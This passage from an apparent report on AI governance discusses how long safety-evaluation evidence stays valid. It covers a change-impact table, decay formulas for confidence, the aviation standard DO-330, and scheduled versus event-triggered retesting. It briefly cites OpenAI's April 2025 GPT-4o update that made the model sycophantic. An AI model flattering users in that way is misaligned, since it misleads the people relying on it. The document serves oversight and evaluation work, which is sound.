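| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Somewhat | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

Suppose a developer has test results showing that a model can't help a novice make a biological weapon. These results depend critically on the model's weights, so a major update makes them invalid. The claim that the model can't help then becomes "unresolved", which means the developer no longer has evidence for it, though it may still be true. Evidence that the developer's servers prevent anyone from copying the weights doesn't depend on what the model can do, so it remains valid. The developer therefore doesn't have to repeat the entire assessment after every change.

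Someone still has to classify each change as minor or major, often before anyone has tested its effects. OpenAI expected its sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 to be subtle. If staff had classed it as a patch, the register's rules would have required them only to confirm that the old evidence still applied. The rules also don't cover the combined effect of many small changes, which can be large, as with the retailer's three one-point losses. Srivastava acknowledges this gap and advises organisations to set a limit on the total.

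The method's time limits depend on how closely a risk needs monitoring. By default, permission to operate a system lasts at most 90 days in the highest of four priority groups, 180 days in the next and 365 days in the other two. Srivastava offers these limits as illustrations and expects each organisation to set and justify its own. The only worked example is an invented customer-service agent that issues refunds. Srivastava lists seven hypotheses to test, including whether teams can keep the method's records at an acceptable cost, but nobody has tested any of them.

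A developer could test the table on its own past updates. Staff who didn't know the outcomes would classify each update, and the developer would then count how many harmful and how many harmless updates the table would have required it to retest.

### Estimating how fast evidence decays

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, suggest basing the date of the next assessment on how fast the evidence loses its value. In their simplest formula, confidence in a decision after t months is

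C₀ × e^(−λt)

C₀ is the starting confidence and λ is the decay rate. The earlier calculation of trust in an AI grader used the same kind of curve. If a decision requires a confidence of at least τ, the evidence expires after

ln(C₀/τ) / λ

With invented values of 95 per cent for C₀, 80 per cent for τ and 0.05 a month for λ, this period is about 3.4 months. Halving the decay rate, λ, doubles it to about seven months.

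The formula is flawed because it eventually reduces confidence to zero. Elsewhere in the paper, confidence falls only to the level that would be justified without any evidence. If that level is 50 per cent and only the confidence above it decays, the same example gives an expiry time of about eight months, more than double the original result at the same decay rate.

Srivastava and Sah call the exponential curve illustrative and note that confidence often falls suddenly, for example when a competing system appears or a regulation changes. They suggest that evidence may last for years for a stable, simple classifier but only weeks for an AI agent in a changing market. They recommend estimating the rate of decline from data instead of choosing a date by convention.

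The data would have to come from repeated assessments. A developer could rerun an assessment's tests at different times after it was completed and record when a conclusion stopped being true. But as with the AI grader's break rate, a precise estimate would need many such cases. If a developer had to reverse two conclusions in 60 months, the expiry time from the first formula could be anywhere from six weeks to three and a half years.

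Pooling results from several developers would narrow this range only if their models and tests were similar enough. Past cases may also be a poor guide if progress speeds up. For now, an exact expiry date calculated from a decay rate would depend mostly on the assumptions used.

### The aviation standard DO-330

Aviation engineers use software tools to help build and check aircraft software, and a faulty tool can let a dangerous error through. DO-330 is the standard for showing that such a tool is fit for its purpose, which engineers call qualifying it. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, describes its rules for using a qualified tool again:

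1. If the tool, its requirements, its supporting records, the required level of assurance and its operating environment are all identical, the old qualification stands.
2. If only the environment has changed, the company has to show that the new environment is equivalent and that the requirements still apply. Otherwise it has to qualify the tool again.
3. If the tool itself has changed, the company has to qualify it again, but an analysis of the change determines which parts of the old evidence it can keep.

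A change requires new evidence if it affects the link between the tool's output and the safety goals it serves. This is a better test than the amount of code changed, since engineers can break a safety function by editing one line, and a large change might not affect that link.

Under DO-330, an old result lapses after a change unless the company can justify keeping it, whereas Google DeepMind's framework lets the old assessment of an updated model stand unless the company finds a reason to doubt it. DO-330's stricter default would be burdensome for a developer that updates its models every few weeks, but a short comparison could be enough when a change is clearly harmless.

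Unlike the other two proposals, DO-330 is in use and aviation regulators enforce it, which is evidence that companies can follow such rules. Zietsman describes the comparison with AI as an analogy, and doesn't measure how often the rules catch a problem or require needless work.

The rules also don't transfer easily to AI models. An engineer can usually predict which functions an edit to an ordinary program will affect, but further training can change a model's behaviour in unexpected areas. Customers of a hosted model often can't use the first rule, because they can't confirm that the provider's software is identical. Zietsman therefore proposes applying the idea to the documents that govern an AI system, such as its system prompt. Each document would list the events that end its validity, a maximum period of validity and the person who has to start the next review. A team could still choose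 a convenient period, but outsiders could at least see it and ask for a justification.

### Choosing between dates and events

Suppose ten changes a year weaken a developer's safety argument, and the developer knows about eight of them when they happen. If it tests only after known changes, it catches those eight immediately and may never find the other two. If it tests only every six months, all ten go unnoticed for three months on average. If it does both, it catches eight immediately and the other two after about three months. These figures are invented and assume that every test works, but they show why scheduled testing is useful as a backup and shouldn't replace testing after known changes.

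Some of the changes happen outside the company. Users may discover a better way to draw out a model's abilities, for example, so OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower bound on what a model can do. An event trigger works only if someone is watching for such discoveries. A scheduled test can pick them up later if the team updates its methods instead of rerunning the old test.

Deadlines are also harder to dispute. Anyone can see that a deadline has passed, but the people who decide whether an update is important enough to retest may be the same people who want to release it. However, if most scheduled tests find nothing, staff may start to treat them as a formality.

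The most defensible arrangement for a frontier developer is probably to test each new model before wide internal use, retest it after changes that could affect a dangerous ability, and set a maximum interval between tests based on the safety margin and the pace of progress. The developer should shorten that interval when progress speeds up. Google DeepMind's framework allows this but doesn't require it.

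An expiry date also needs a rule for what happens once it passes. Shutting down a widely used model because a test is a week late could do more harm than the delay. Under Srivastava's rules, evidence that needs retesting can support the system's existing use until a stated deadline, but it can't justify giving the system more authority. A developer could likewise keep an existing model running for a few weeks while finishing a late assessment, but not give the model new tools or open it to more users.
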